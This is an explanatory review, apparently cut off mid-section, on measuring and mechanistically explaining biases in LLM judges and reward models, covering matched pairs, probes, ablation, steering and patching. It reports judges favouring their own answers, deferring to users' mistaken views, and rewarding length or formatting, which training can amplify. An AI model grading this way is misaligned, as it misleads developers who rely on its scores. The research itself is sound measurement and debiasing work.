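# Mechanistic explanations of known biases in LLM judges

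## LLM judges, their biases and what a mechanistic explanation is

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that a developer prompts to grade other models' answers. Developers use them because human graders are slow and expensive, and because an open-ended request like "write a travel blog post about Hawaii" has no answer key. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

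They also found that verdicts changed with factors unrelated to quality, such as which answer came first. Later studies have found many more of these factors. Most of these studies change the judge's input and measure the effect on its score, without examining the model's internals. A smaller and newer body of work looks for where in the model's computation, for example, an answer's length leads to a higher score.

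### Judges and reward models

In pairwise judging, the model sees a question with two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise judging it sees one answer and gives it a score, for example from 1 to 10. Zheng and colleagues noted a cost on each side. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models under comparison, while single scores can miss small differences and tend to drift when someone swaps in a different judge. (Some work adds a listwise form, as *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) notes, but the two basic forms dominate.)

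The verdicts determine how models rank on benchmarks, and developers can also use them in training. They can filter data by keeping the answers that score well, or use the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers and shifts towards whatever scored highly. Reinforcement learning is the most worrying use because even small scoring biases can grow under optimisation, as *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) notes in explaining why it is a hard test for a judge. Sometimes the same judge is used for both training and evaluation. In the training experiment in *Rubricon* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored the answers during training and also graded the finished model on held-out health questions. If that judge favoured answers with headings, the model could learn to add headings and the evaluation would count them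 as progress. Experts wrote the rubrics for the final evaluation, which limits this risk but doesn't remove it.

A reward model is a different object with a similar job. Developers train it to give an answer a single number, usually so that the number can train other models. They take a language model and add a small layer, often a linear one, that turns the model's last internal vector into a score; *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the standard design. The training data are pairs of answers in which an annotator chose one, $y_a$, over the other, $y_b$, for the same input $x$. *GRAM* (2025) gives the usual loss:

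$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ converts the difference between the two scores to a probability. Training pushes the chosen answer's score above the other's. The formula doesn't include the annotator's reason for choosing it, so if annotators tended to choose longer answers, rewarding length is an easy way to reduce the loss.

The distinction between LLM judges and reward models has become less clear. Some reward models now write a critique before giving a score, as a judge does, and *RewardBench* (2024) proposes the name "generative reward modeling" for judge verdicts used in training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline that, for tasks without a checkable answer, replaces single-number reward models with the model being trained, which grades answers against rubrics.

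How a judge gives its verdict affects how researchers can study its internals. A prompted judge answers in words, and its user can rewrite the instructions. A single-number reward model takes a conversation and returns a score, with no natural place to write "ignore length". It also computes that score from an internal vector in one short step, so editing the vector changes the score almost directly. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports edits of this kind in five reward models but no prompted judges. Its results are often relevant to prompted judges, but only by analogy.

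### The biases

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, give a definition for pointwise judges. Let $x$ be a question with its answer, $s(x)$ the judge's score, and $T$ a change that touches only the surface, such as the tone or the stated author, and leaves the facts and logic alone. An unbiased judge satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[s(T(x))] = \mathbb{E}[s(x)]$$

and a systematic gap between the two sides is bias. The inputs $x$ and $T(x)$ form a matched pair: they differ only in the cue under test. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, separate bias from plain error. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because it missed the mistake is wrong, and that alone doesn't make it biased.

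Zhou and colleagues illustrate most of the common biases with the toy question of whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. Under position bias, the judge picks the correct answer only when it comes first, or only when it comes second. Zheng and colleagues found this with real answers when GPT-4 preferred one chatbot's reply, then chose the other's after they swapped the order. Under length bias, the judge prefers a wrong answer padded with talk of examining the decimals in detail to a bare correct one. Fein and colleagues found the opposite effect in several newer reward models, which gave correct answers lower scores for being wordy. The makers of these models had curated the training data to discourage verbosity. The term "length bias" therefore has to cover sensitivity to length in either direction.

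A judge that defers to confident answers scores "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater" above a hedged but correct reply. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, built a test of this by wording wrong answers assertively and right answers tentatively. Deference to the user, usually called sycophancy, can occur only when the question includes the user's opinion. If the user writes that 0.11 is larger, a sycophantic judge scores an answer that agrees above one that corrects the mistake.

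A judge shows formatting bias when headings, bold type or typeset equations lead it to prefer a wrong answer to a right one in plain text. This bias gets less attention than position bias, though *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found it by far the larger of the two across five judges. Sensitivity to tone is a similar bias, in which the judge rewards an answer for calling it "wonderful and exciting" that 0.11 is greater. A related bias comes from labels added to an answer without changing its text. Xu and colleagues, for instance, put "GPT-4:" in front of an answer, or added a note that 92% of reviewers had found it helpful.

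Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own answers above equally good answers from other models, for example when GPT-4 compares its own answers with another model's. Zheng and colleagues could not determine whether judges have this bias, because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. More recently, *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reported it in judges that handle images as well as text. Self-preference is easy to confuse with the effect of a "GPT-4:" label, but a judge can favour its own writing when it is unlabelled, and can also favour text it did not write because a famous name is attached.

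### From tokens to a verdict

Nearly all current judges are transformers. A judge's input consists of the instructions, the question and the answers. The transformer splits this input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) is a typical smaller model, with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

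Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each part adds its output to the vector already there. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, leaving out a rescaling step,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ holds the vectors after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ holds them after attention has made its addition but before the MLP has. The running vector at each token is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and whatever one layer writes into it stays there for later layers to read unless one of them deletes it. Since everything enters by addition, a researcher can split the final vector into the contributions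 of separate components, and can add or subtract something of their own along the way.

Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head moves information between tokens by reading from the vector at one token and writing to the vector at another. The MLP transforms each token's vector separately. In a judge, one would therefore expect heads to move information about the answers to the tokens where the model computes its verdict, and MLPs to do much of the processing that turns this information into something like "good" or "poor".

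Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In a pairwise prompt, the model therefore processes the first answer without access to the second, but processes the second with access to the first. This asymmetry is present even before training. Zheng and colleagues suspected that position bias might come from this left-to-right design or from the training data, but left the question open. Because only the last token of the prompt can attend to the whole prompt, it is the natural place to look for the verdict.

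At the end, a step called unembedding turns the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. A pairwise verdict depends on whether "A" or "B" is more probable. For ratings, *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) uses the expected rating, which is the sum of each rating times its probability. Suppose a judge puts probability 0.2 on a rating of 3, 0.5 on 4 and 0.3 on 5. The expected rating is 4.1. If an invented citation moves 0.1 of that probability from 3 to 5, the expected rating rises to 4.3, but the most likely rating is still 4, so the printed score would not show the bias.

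All this is simplest when the judge gives its verdict immediately. If it writes out its reasoning first, a cue can also affect the verdict through that text, and the last token before the verdict comes after all of it. Xu and colleagues checked that the outward pattern of bias also held with reasoning, but their judges scored without it by default, so their internal results apply most directly to immediate verdicts.

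This account also applies to a reward model that outputs a single number, except for the last step. The model produces that number with an extra layer instead of unembedding, typically at the token that ends the response.

### Three levels of explanation

Suppose a judge scores answers higher when they cite a book that doesn't exist. One kind of explanation lists invented citations as a cue that raises scores, along with the size of the effect and the judges that show it. This describes only inputs and outputs. A benchmark designer can use it to decide what to watch for, but it applies to little beyond the inputs that people have tested.

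A second kind of explanation identifies a direction. The residual stream's vectors are points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and adding a fake citation may shift the point in roughly the same direction whatever the question. If so, a researcher can push a clean input along that direction, or push a biased one back, and see whether the score changes accordingly. Xu and colleagues did this for their seven kinds of cue in open-weight judges, models whose internals anyone can inspect. Pushing one way reproduced biased scores on clean inputs, and pushing back restored the original scores on biased ones. Pushes of the same size in random directions had about a tenth of the effect. This is good evidence that the direction can control the score but weaker evidence about how the judge normally produces it, and Xu and colleagues do not claim to have found the judge's natural pathway.

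The third kind, a circuit, would supply that pathway. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the model's computational graph whose nodes are components such as heads and MLPs and whose edges are the flow of information between them. For the fake citation, a circuit would show which heads attend to it, how the MLPs process it, and how it reaches the rating. Feldhus and colleagues have traced circuits for judging itself. In their account, a shared set of components forms the judgment, and separate late branches turn it into a rating or a yes-or-no answer. This would explain why Gemma-3-12B rated two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, yet answered "No" when asked in a yes-or-no format whether they were similar. But this example concerns sensitivity to the requested output format, and the circuit doesn't show how length or a flattering label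 affects the verdict.

Researchers use "mechanistic" for work at both the second and third levels, which causes some confusion. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four uses of the word, from a narrow one that requires causal claims about a model's internal representations to a broad one that covers any interpretability research. Fein and colleagues specify that they mean removing a direction and measuring the causal change in the reward, and they do not offer circuits. They make this edit at the final layer, just before the reward head, so it can show that information about length is present there and affects the score, but not how it got there.

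*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts a stricter definition from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, which requires a continuous, step-by-step causal chain. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe another, which requires the complete path from input to output. They point out that even induction heads (attention heads that continue a repeated pattern), the field's standard example of a mechanism, don't meet it. The work on directions meets neither definition, but a direction may be enough for someone who only wants to remove the bias.

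### Editing the judge or instructing it

The practical case for studying a biased judge's internals depends on doing better than the obvious fix, which is to tell the judge to ignore the cue. Such warnings can help substantially, but their effects are uneven. When Yin and colleagues warned Gemma 4 26B about false authority, it chose the right answer over a wrong one with fabricated citations in 74.8% of cases, up from 51.0%. A warning about answer order slightly lowered Claude Opus 4.6's consistency when the answers were swapped, from 87.4% to 85.6%.

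An internal edit is any change to the model's activations while it runs. It works on reward models that take no instructions, doesn't depend on the judge understanding a warning or complying with it, and needs no second call to the model. But it requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or GPT. A direction may also encode more than the bias. Fein and colleagues, for example, could not reduce reward models' agreement with mistaken users without losing helpful agreement or causing some other problem. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that correctly locating a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour, and that an edit that works in one model or setting may fail in another.

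So far the two approaches have mostly been tested on different kinds of judges. Yin and colleagues tested prompts on large prompted judges, while Fein and colleagues tested edits on reward models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. Two of the three judges in the prompting study, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b, have openly published weights, so researchers could try both fixes on the same judge.

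## Showing that a judge is biased and not just right or unsure

Before looking for the mechanism behind a bias, researchers have to measure the judge's outward behaviour and rule out that it was simply right or guessing. Suppose they find a direction in the activations that separates the cases where a judge chose its own answer from those where it chose a rival's. This direction may not represent self-preference. If the judge's own answers were usually better, the direction may simply encode quality, and removing it would make the judge worse at its job. If the judge was mostly guessing, the direction may encode whatever tipped the guesses, such as which answer came first.

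Length raises the same problem. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models rank one another's answers to 620 questions from practising doctors. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher out of eight, even after they controlled for which model wrote it. This correlation can't show whether the judges favoured length itself or ranked longer answers higher because they covered more of what the doctor needed to know.

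### Building matched pairs

The way out is to use matched pairs. How hard they are to build depends on the cue.

Position bias is the easiest to show. Soumik puts the same answer in both slots, so any preference must come from the order. Label bias is nearly as easy, because a researcher can add a label without changing the answer. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) does this with invented metadata, for example marking an answer's author as a human, an LLM or an expert. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models score sets of story ingredients that models had picked from a fixed list. They told the judge that a set was "your own selection" or that it came from "another language model", whether or not this was true. All ten judges scored the same sets higher under the "own" label, so quality can't explain the difference.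 The average gain was between 0.29 and 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, depending on the criterion.

Cues in the wording are harder to test, because a rewrite that changes the tone or length can also change the quality. Zhou and colleagues handle this by rewriting the better answer to remove the feature under test and the worse answer to add it, so a judge that follows the feature picks the wrong answer. Each pair has a correct answer, whereas a competent judge would have to declare a tie between two equally good answers. But a wrong verdict could also mean that the judge couldn't distinguish the better answer even before the edits, so the researcher also needs its accuracy on the original pairs.

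### Padding and truncation

For length, Soumik uses two sets of pairs, one in which length and quality come apart and one in which they go together.

The padding set has 50 pairs, each with a short answer (64 words on average) and an expanded version (178 words on average) meant to elaborate without adding new facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both, so authorship can't favour either version. The padding score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer minus the share in which it prefers the shorter one. A judge that always declared a tie would score 0.

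The truncation set has 25 pairs. Each contains a thorough answer, averaging 485 words, and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length at a sentence boundary. Here the longer answer really is more complete, and accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers it. With no debiasing, the five judges scored as follows:

| Judge | Padding score | Truncation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.88 |
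| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 1.00 |

High truncation accuracy is informative only alongside the padding score, since a judge that only counted words would get every pair right. Llama and the two Gemini models combine high accuracy with a clearly positive padding score, which is what a preference for length would produce. They may also recognise completeness, but these pairs can't show it. GPT-4o and Claude combine high accuracy with a padding score near or below zero, which suggests that they reward content and give no credit for filler. Claude doesn't simply prefer short answers, because a judge that did would have low truncation accuracy as well as a negative padding score. None of the five judges has both a padding score of zero and an accuracy near 0.5, which would mean that it couldn't tell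 the answers apart and that its padding score was no evidence of being unbiased.

The samples are small. Claude's −0.12 means that, out of 50 pairs, it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one. If Claude had declared no ties, coin flips would produce a gap at least that large about half the time, so the score doesn't establish a preference for brevity. Llama's +0.44 means it chose the longer answer 22 more times than the shorter one, which would very rarely happen by chance.

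The padding set is also flawed because the "expanded" answer in some pairs is shorter than the original. Soumik gives this as the reason the longer answer is in the second slot in 16 of the 50 pairs. The original analysis partly confused an answer's slot with its length. The revised scores above use word counts instead, but a leftover line in the paper still says that all five judges prefer the shorter answer.

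### When the judge's own answer really is better

How often a judge prefers its own answers can reflect the quality of those answers as well as bias. In the medical test, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, while Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own above 18.8%. These rates make Opus look extremely biased and Qwen look unbiased, but the judges as a group also ranked Opus's answers first and Qwen's last.

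Ansari and colleagues therefore keep the answer fixed and change the judge. For each answer, they take the average rank given by the seven other judges and subtract the rank given by the model that wrote it. On this measure, all eight judges favour their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The figure is 0.97 for Opus and 0.32 for Qwen.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show algebraically why this works. They study whether judges favour answers from their own model family, using four families. They write the support that judge family $j$ gives to candidate family $c$ as

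$$P(j,c) = \mu + a_j + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_j$ is the judge's general generosity, $b_c$ is the general strength of the candidate's answers, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is any extra support particular to that judge and that candidate. Favouritism towards one's own family $f$ is $\gamma_{ff}$. A natural approach is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three. That comparison works out to $\frac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$, which still contains the strength of the answers. Comparing the support that family $f$ gets from its own judge with the support it gets from the other three judges gives $\frac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$, and the strength term is gone.

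The uncorrected score correlated at 0.95 with the strength of a model family's answers. It made Qwen look heavily biased (0.160) and Yi unbiased (−0.004), but the corrected score was 0.076 for both.

### Gold labels from other models' votes

A researcher can also check directly whether the judge picks the better answer. Mathematics problems have answer keys, and code has tests. Open-ended requests have neither, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes its "gold" labels from the votes of three other models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

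They treat a judge's score for an answer as its quality plus the judge's bias towards it. Let $\delta$ be the quality gap between the judge's own answer and its rival's, and let $b$ be the judge's bias towards its own. Their measure of self-preference is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)]$$

where $\sigma$ again turns a difference in scores into a probability. This is the rate at which the judge picks itself minus the rate at which an unbiased judge would pick it, and the panel's votes supply the second term. For example, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to Llama-3.1-70B's in 52.3% of cases, while Llama, judging the same pairs, preferred Qwen's in 50.0%. That could pass for mild self-preference, except that the panel preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5%.

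The panel can stand in for an unbiased judge only if its members' biases are small or cancel out, and shared biases do not cancel. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that LLM judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with raw length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. If all three voters overrate long answers, an unbiased judge that writes short answers will seem to favour itself, because it rates them higher than the panel does. If the judge under test overrates long answers too, the subtraction hides that bias.

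Chen and colleagues compared their panel with human annotators on 100 pairs of answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model. The overall results were similar, with the larger model winning 66% of the time according to the panel and 63% according to the humans. But the two agreed on only 74% of individual pairs, and labellers with those win rates would agree on about 54% by chance. A win rate can still be accurate despite these errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel. They matter much more when a researcher uses the labels to sort individual pairs, for instance to collect activations from every case in which a judge wrongly chose its own answer. Awuni and colleagues found even weaker agreement with a panel of smaller open models, which matched the human consensus on 57.1% of items. Always giving the most common label would have matched 42.1%.

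### When the judge is guessing

Even with perfect labels, an unsure judge can look biased. Suppose a researcher selects 100 pairs in which the judge's own answer is the worse one. If the judge recognizes this in 40 pairs and guesses at random on the other 60, it will pick its own answer about 30 times without any bias, because the only possible mistake on these pairs is picking its own answer.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies counted many such guesses as self-preference. The risk is high because a judge that got a question wrong may also find it hard to grade. Their remedy is a null baseline, an estimate of how often the judge would choose an equally bad answer that it didn't write:

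1. Take the questions on which the judge's answer loses to a reference model's answer, according to an answer key or gold labels.
2. Have the judge compare its own answer with the reference answer in both orders, and average the probability that it gives to its own.
3. Find another model's answer to the same question that also loses to the reference answer. Have the judge compare this stand-in with the reference answer in the same way. If several stand-ins exist, average over them.
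4. For each question, subtract the stand-in's probability from the probability for the judge's own answer, then test whether the average difference is above zero.

In the example, the judge would also pick the stand-in about 30 times, so the difference would be zero. If it instead picked itself 36 times and the stand-in 30 times, self-preference would account for 6 points. The other 30, or 83% of the original figure, would have nothing to do with authorship.

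Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier experiments with this baseline and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the rate of wrongly choosing its own answer fell from 35.5% to 0.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 62.0% to 19.3% for Qwen2.5-72B. Some of these judges therefore do prefer their own answers, but much less than the raw rates suggest.

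The 89.6% appears to be a plain average over 50 combinations of judge and dataset. In 16 of them the reduction is more than 100%, because the judge favored the stand-ins more than its own answers. Capping those at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. "Uncertainty" is also a narrow name for what the baseline removes, which is the effect of anything that draws the judge to a bad answer regardless of who wrote it. That includes guessing, but it could also include length or a confident tone. Roytburg and colleagues show that the judges' votes were about as evenly split when they assessed stand-ins as when they assessed their own answers (the correlation was 0.85). This is consistent with guessing but doesn't rule out the other explanations.

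Guessing can't explain all of the medical result. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would rank its own 4.5 on average. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2, so random ranking would make Opus look biased against itself, but it ranked them first nearly every time. Random ranking would make a judge with weak answers look biased toward itself, so guessing could explain some of the apparent self-preference of the two Qwen judges. Ansari and colleagues reported these results before the physicians had finished their review, so there are no human labels yet, and a judge that rates its own answer higher than the panel does could be right.

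### Checks before opening the model

A set of pairs should pass these checks before anyone uses it to study activations:

1. **The pairs differ in the cue and not in quality.** The researcher should measure the cue in the finished pairs and have people check the quality of a sample. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, count two answers as equal if their average scores from two strong models are within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Human experts agreed with the resulting classifications of equal and unequal pairs in 79.8% of deliberately close cases, so even careful matching leaves some doubt.

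2. **The judge can tell good answers from bad ones.** Yang and colleagues require at least 80% accuracy on pairs whose scores differ by 2.5 points or more. Chae and colleagues show what can happen without such a check. In their unlabelled test, judges seemed to favour their own selections by 0.181 points after controls for quality and severity. The effect fell to 0.003 when they dropped two judges that gave most selections one of two adjacent scores.

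3. **The verdict survives a change of order.** A judge that guesses independently each time will reverse its verdict on at most half of the pairs when the answers swap places. Awuni and colleagues found reversals on 55.4% of pairs overall and 78.8% for Gemma, so order itself was driving many verdicts. Averaging over both orders turns a reversed pair into a tie, which also discards any real preference the judge had. Order effects can even make a judge look fair. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B had a self-preference score of almost exactly zero, but it chose its own answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time, where coin flips would give 25%.

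4. **The effect exceeds a baseline without the cue.** For self-preference, this means a comparison in which none of the answers is the judge's own. The baseline can change the direction of the result as well as its size. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in both orders in 19.3% of equal-quality pairs. In similar pairs between two other models, it chose a designated answer in both orders 42.2% of the time, so it was biased against itself.

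5. **Enough pairs remain.** Strong judges make few mistakes, which leaves few pairs on which they could wrongly choose themselves. Qwen2.5-72B had only 20 such pairs on a set of 500 mathematics problems. That was enough to detect a large effect, but it is very little data for training a probe.

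## Choosing a method: probes, attribution, patching, ablation and steering

With a sound set of matched pairs, a researcher can record a judge's activations, change them while the judge runs, or do both. Which of these is enough depends on the claim. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, keep three claims apart:

1. A classifier can decode some property, such as which answer people preferred, from the judge's activations.
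2. Editing those activations changes the verdict.
3. The judge actually used that information to reach its verdict.

Probes can show only that information is decodable from a judge's activations. Patching, ablation and steering can show that an edit changes the verdict, but that doesn't establish that the judge used the information. For example, adding a strong enough vector that makes the token "A" more likely will flip almost any pairwise verdict, whatever the judge's original reasons. Mukherjee and Sitaram studied 64 models and make no claim about whether the models used the information. Across 39 judges, they found almost no correlation (0.06) between how early in the network an edit could flip the verdict and how much a probe improved on that verdict.

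### A toy judge

Suppose a judge's activations for an answer consist of two numbers, quality and length, and it computes

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + 0.5 \times \text{length}$$

A short correct answer at (2, 0) scores 2.0 and loses to a long wrong answer at (1, 3), which scores 2.5. The bias is easy to find here because length has its own axis, (0, 1). In a real judge, length is more likely to be a direction involving thousands of coordinates, which the researcher has to estimate from examples.

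### Difference in means

The simplest estimate takes the average activation over inputs with the cue, $\bar h^+$, subtracts the average over inputs without it, $\bar h^-$, and scales the result to length 1:

$$p = \frac{\bar h^+ - \bar h^-}{\lVert \bar h^+ - \bar h^- \rVert}$$

Fein and colleagues find a direction for length by contrasting wordy and concise correct answers to the same maths question. For hedging, they contrast the same answer with and without an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure".

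Anything else that differs on average between the two groups also ends up in $p$. In the toy judge, padding an answer by 4 units without changing its quality gives a difference of (0, 4), which scales to the correct axis, (0, 1). If the researcher instead collects long and short answers from ordinary data, and the long ones are on average 4 units longer and 3 points better, the difference is (3, 4), which scales to (0.6, 0.8), a mixture of length and quality. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that topic, style and length can contaminate a difference in means, and that some imbalance can remain even after balancing.

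### Linear probes and shuffled labels

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property $y$, such as whether an answer is the longer of two, from an activation $h$:

$$P(y = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to separate the examples. The weights are also a direction that a researcher can remove or add. But a property can be easy to decode even if no later layer uses it.

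High accuracy may not even show that the activations encode the property in any useful sense, because a flexible probe can memorise its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this while predicting parts of speech from a language model's vectors. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it, which it could do only by memorising. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

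$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the vectors. The control also changed which layer looked best. The model's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

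Shuffling labels can also control for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still use position, so how much the real probe outperforms it measures what the real probe decodes beyond position. To control for answer length when probing a judge, a researcher could shuffle the "better" and "worse" labels among answers of similar length.

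An ordinary shuffled-label control can rule out memorising, but not reliance on surface features. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges' verdicts agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, while a probe on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%. But always picking the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. When the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe's accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% with shuffled labels. The activations therefore contained some preference information, but nearly half of the probe's original margin over chance had depended on surface features.

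### Removing a direction or a component

Ablation removes something and measures what changes. To remove a direction $p$ of length 1 from an activation, subtract the component that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Fein and colleagues multiply the subtracted term by a strength $\alpha$, which they set to 1 (full removal) in all but one of their experiments. When they remove several directions at once, they first make them perpendicular to avoid subtracting any overlap twice.

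Here is what the projection does to the toy judge with the correct axis and with the tilted direction from the confounded data:

| Direction removed | Resulting score | Short right answer | Long wrong answer | Gap for one point of quality at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | quality + 0.5 × length | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| (0, 1) | quality | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.4 × quality − 0.3 × length | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.4 |

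With either edit, the judge scores the right answer higher. The tilted edit gives that answer a larger lead (1.3 against 1.0), so a researcher who tested only on pairs like this one would choose it, even though it is the worse edit. It cuts the judge's sensitivity to quality by 60% and makes the judge penalize length instead of rewarding it. To detect this, the researcher also needs pairs that differ in quality but not in length.

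*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that if the unwanted concept correlates with the task label, a trained probe can rely on features required for the task, and projecting out the probe's direction then damages those features. In an extreme case, the first projection destroys the task feature and leaves the concept untouched.

Matched pairs remove this source of tilt, but others can remain. The model's own directions for length and quality may not be perpendicular, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that changing one feature then also changes the other. In one of its examples, steering a model towards positive sentiment also makes it refuse fewer harmful requests.

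A researcher can also ablate a whole attention head or MLP, usually by setting its output to zero. If the verdict changes, the component has some influence on it, but zero may be a value that later layers never receive in normal operation. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, warn that the result of any ablation may reflect this kind of disruption rather than the component's usual job. An unchanged verdict doesn't prove that the component was doing nothing, because normally inactive components may take over when a researcher ablates it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence of this effect.

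### Steering

Steering adds a chosen amount of a direction $v$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

In the toy judge, adding 3 units of (0, 1) to the short correct answer raises its score from 2.0 to 3.5. Steering like this is a convenient test of causal influence because the researcher can push in either direction and vary the strength.

Steering is less convenient as a fix. Subtracting 3 units of length from both toy answers lowers both scores by 1.5, so the wrong answer still scores 0.5 higher. Projection works because it subtracts more from the longer answer. Xu and colleagues restored scores by steering in the opposite direction, but they had biased the inputs themselves and knew the scores had dropped. In ordinary use, someone would first have to work out which inputs needed correcting and by how much.

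Steering strength also needs care, because strong steering can break the judge. Xu and colleagues searched for the greatest strength that kept at least 93% of outputs valid and preserved the ranking of the inputs at least as well as a comparable edit to the text did.

A steering direction can fail more subtly by representing an output instead of the cue. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examined models that decide whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. When the models failed on contradictions, they nearly always answered "entailment", so a vector built from the difference between successes and failures mostly captured the difference between the two labels. Steering with that vector could override the label without improving the reasoning. A version derived by principal component analysis reduced accuracy on true entailments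 to 44.2%.

Judges can have the same problem. Xu and colleagues estimate their directions from cases where the cue moved the score past a two-point threshold. That is sensible for explaining score changes, but the resulting direction could partly represent "give a lower score". *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity* proposes balancing successes and failures across labels, or removing the part of the direction that points towards the output tokens.

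Another useful test for a pairwise judge is to swap the letters that stand for the answers. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) applied this test to steering vectors in general. The average effect, measured against random directions, was 4.94 with the original letters and 0.00 with the letters reversed. Much of the apparent control over behaviour may therefore have been control over which letter the model chose.

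### Activation patching

Patching inserts values that the judge itself computed on another input. This brings it closer than steering to the question of what the judge used. Zhang and Nanda describe three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean input and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted input and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted input again, but replace one component's activation with the saved value.

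If $m$ is a measure of the output, the effect of the patch is

$$\text{recovered fraction} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

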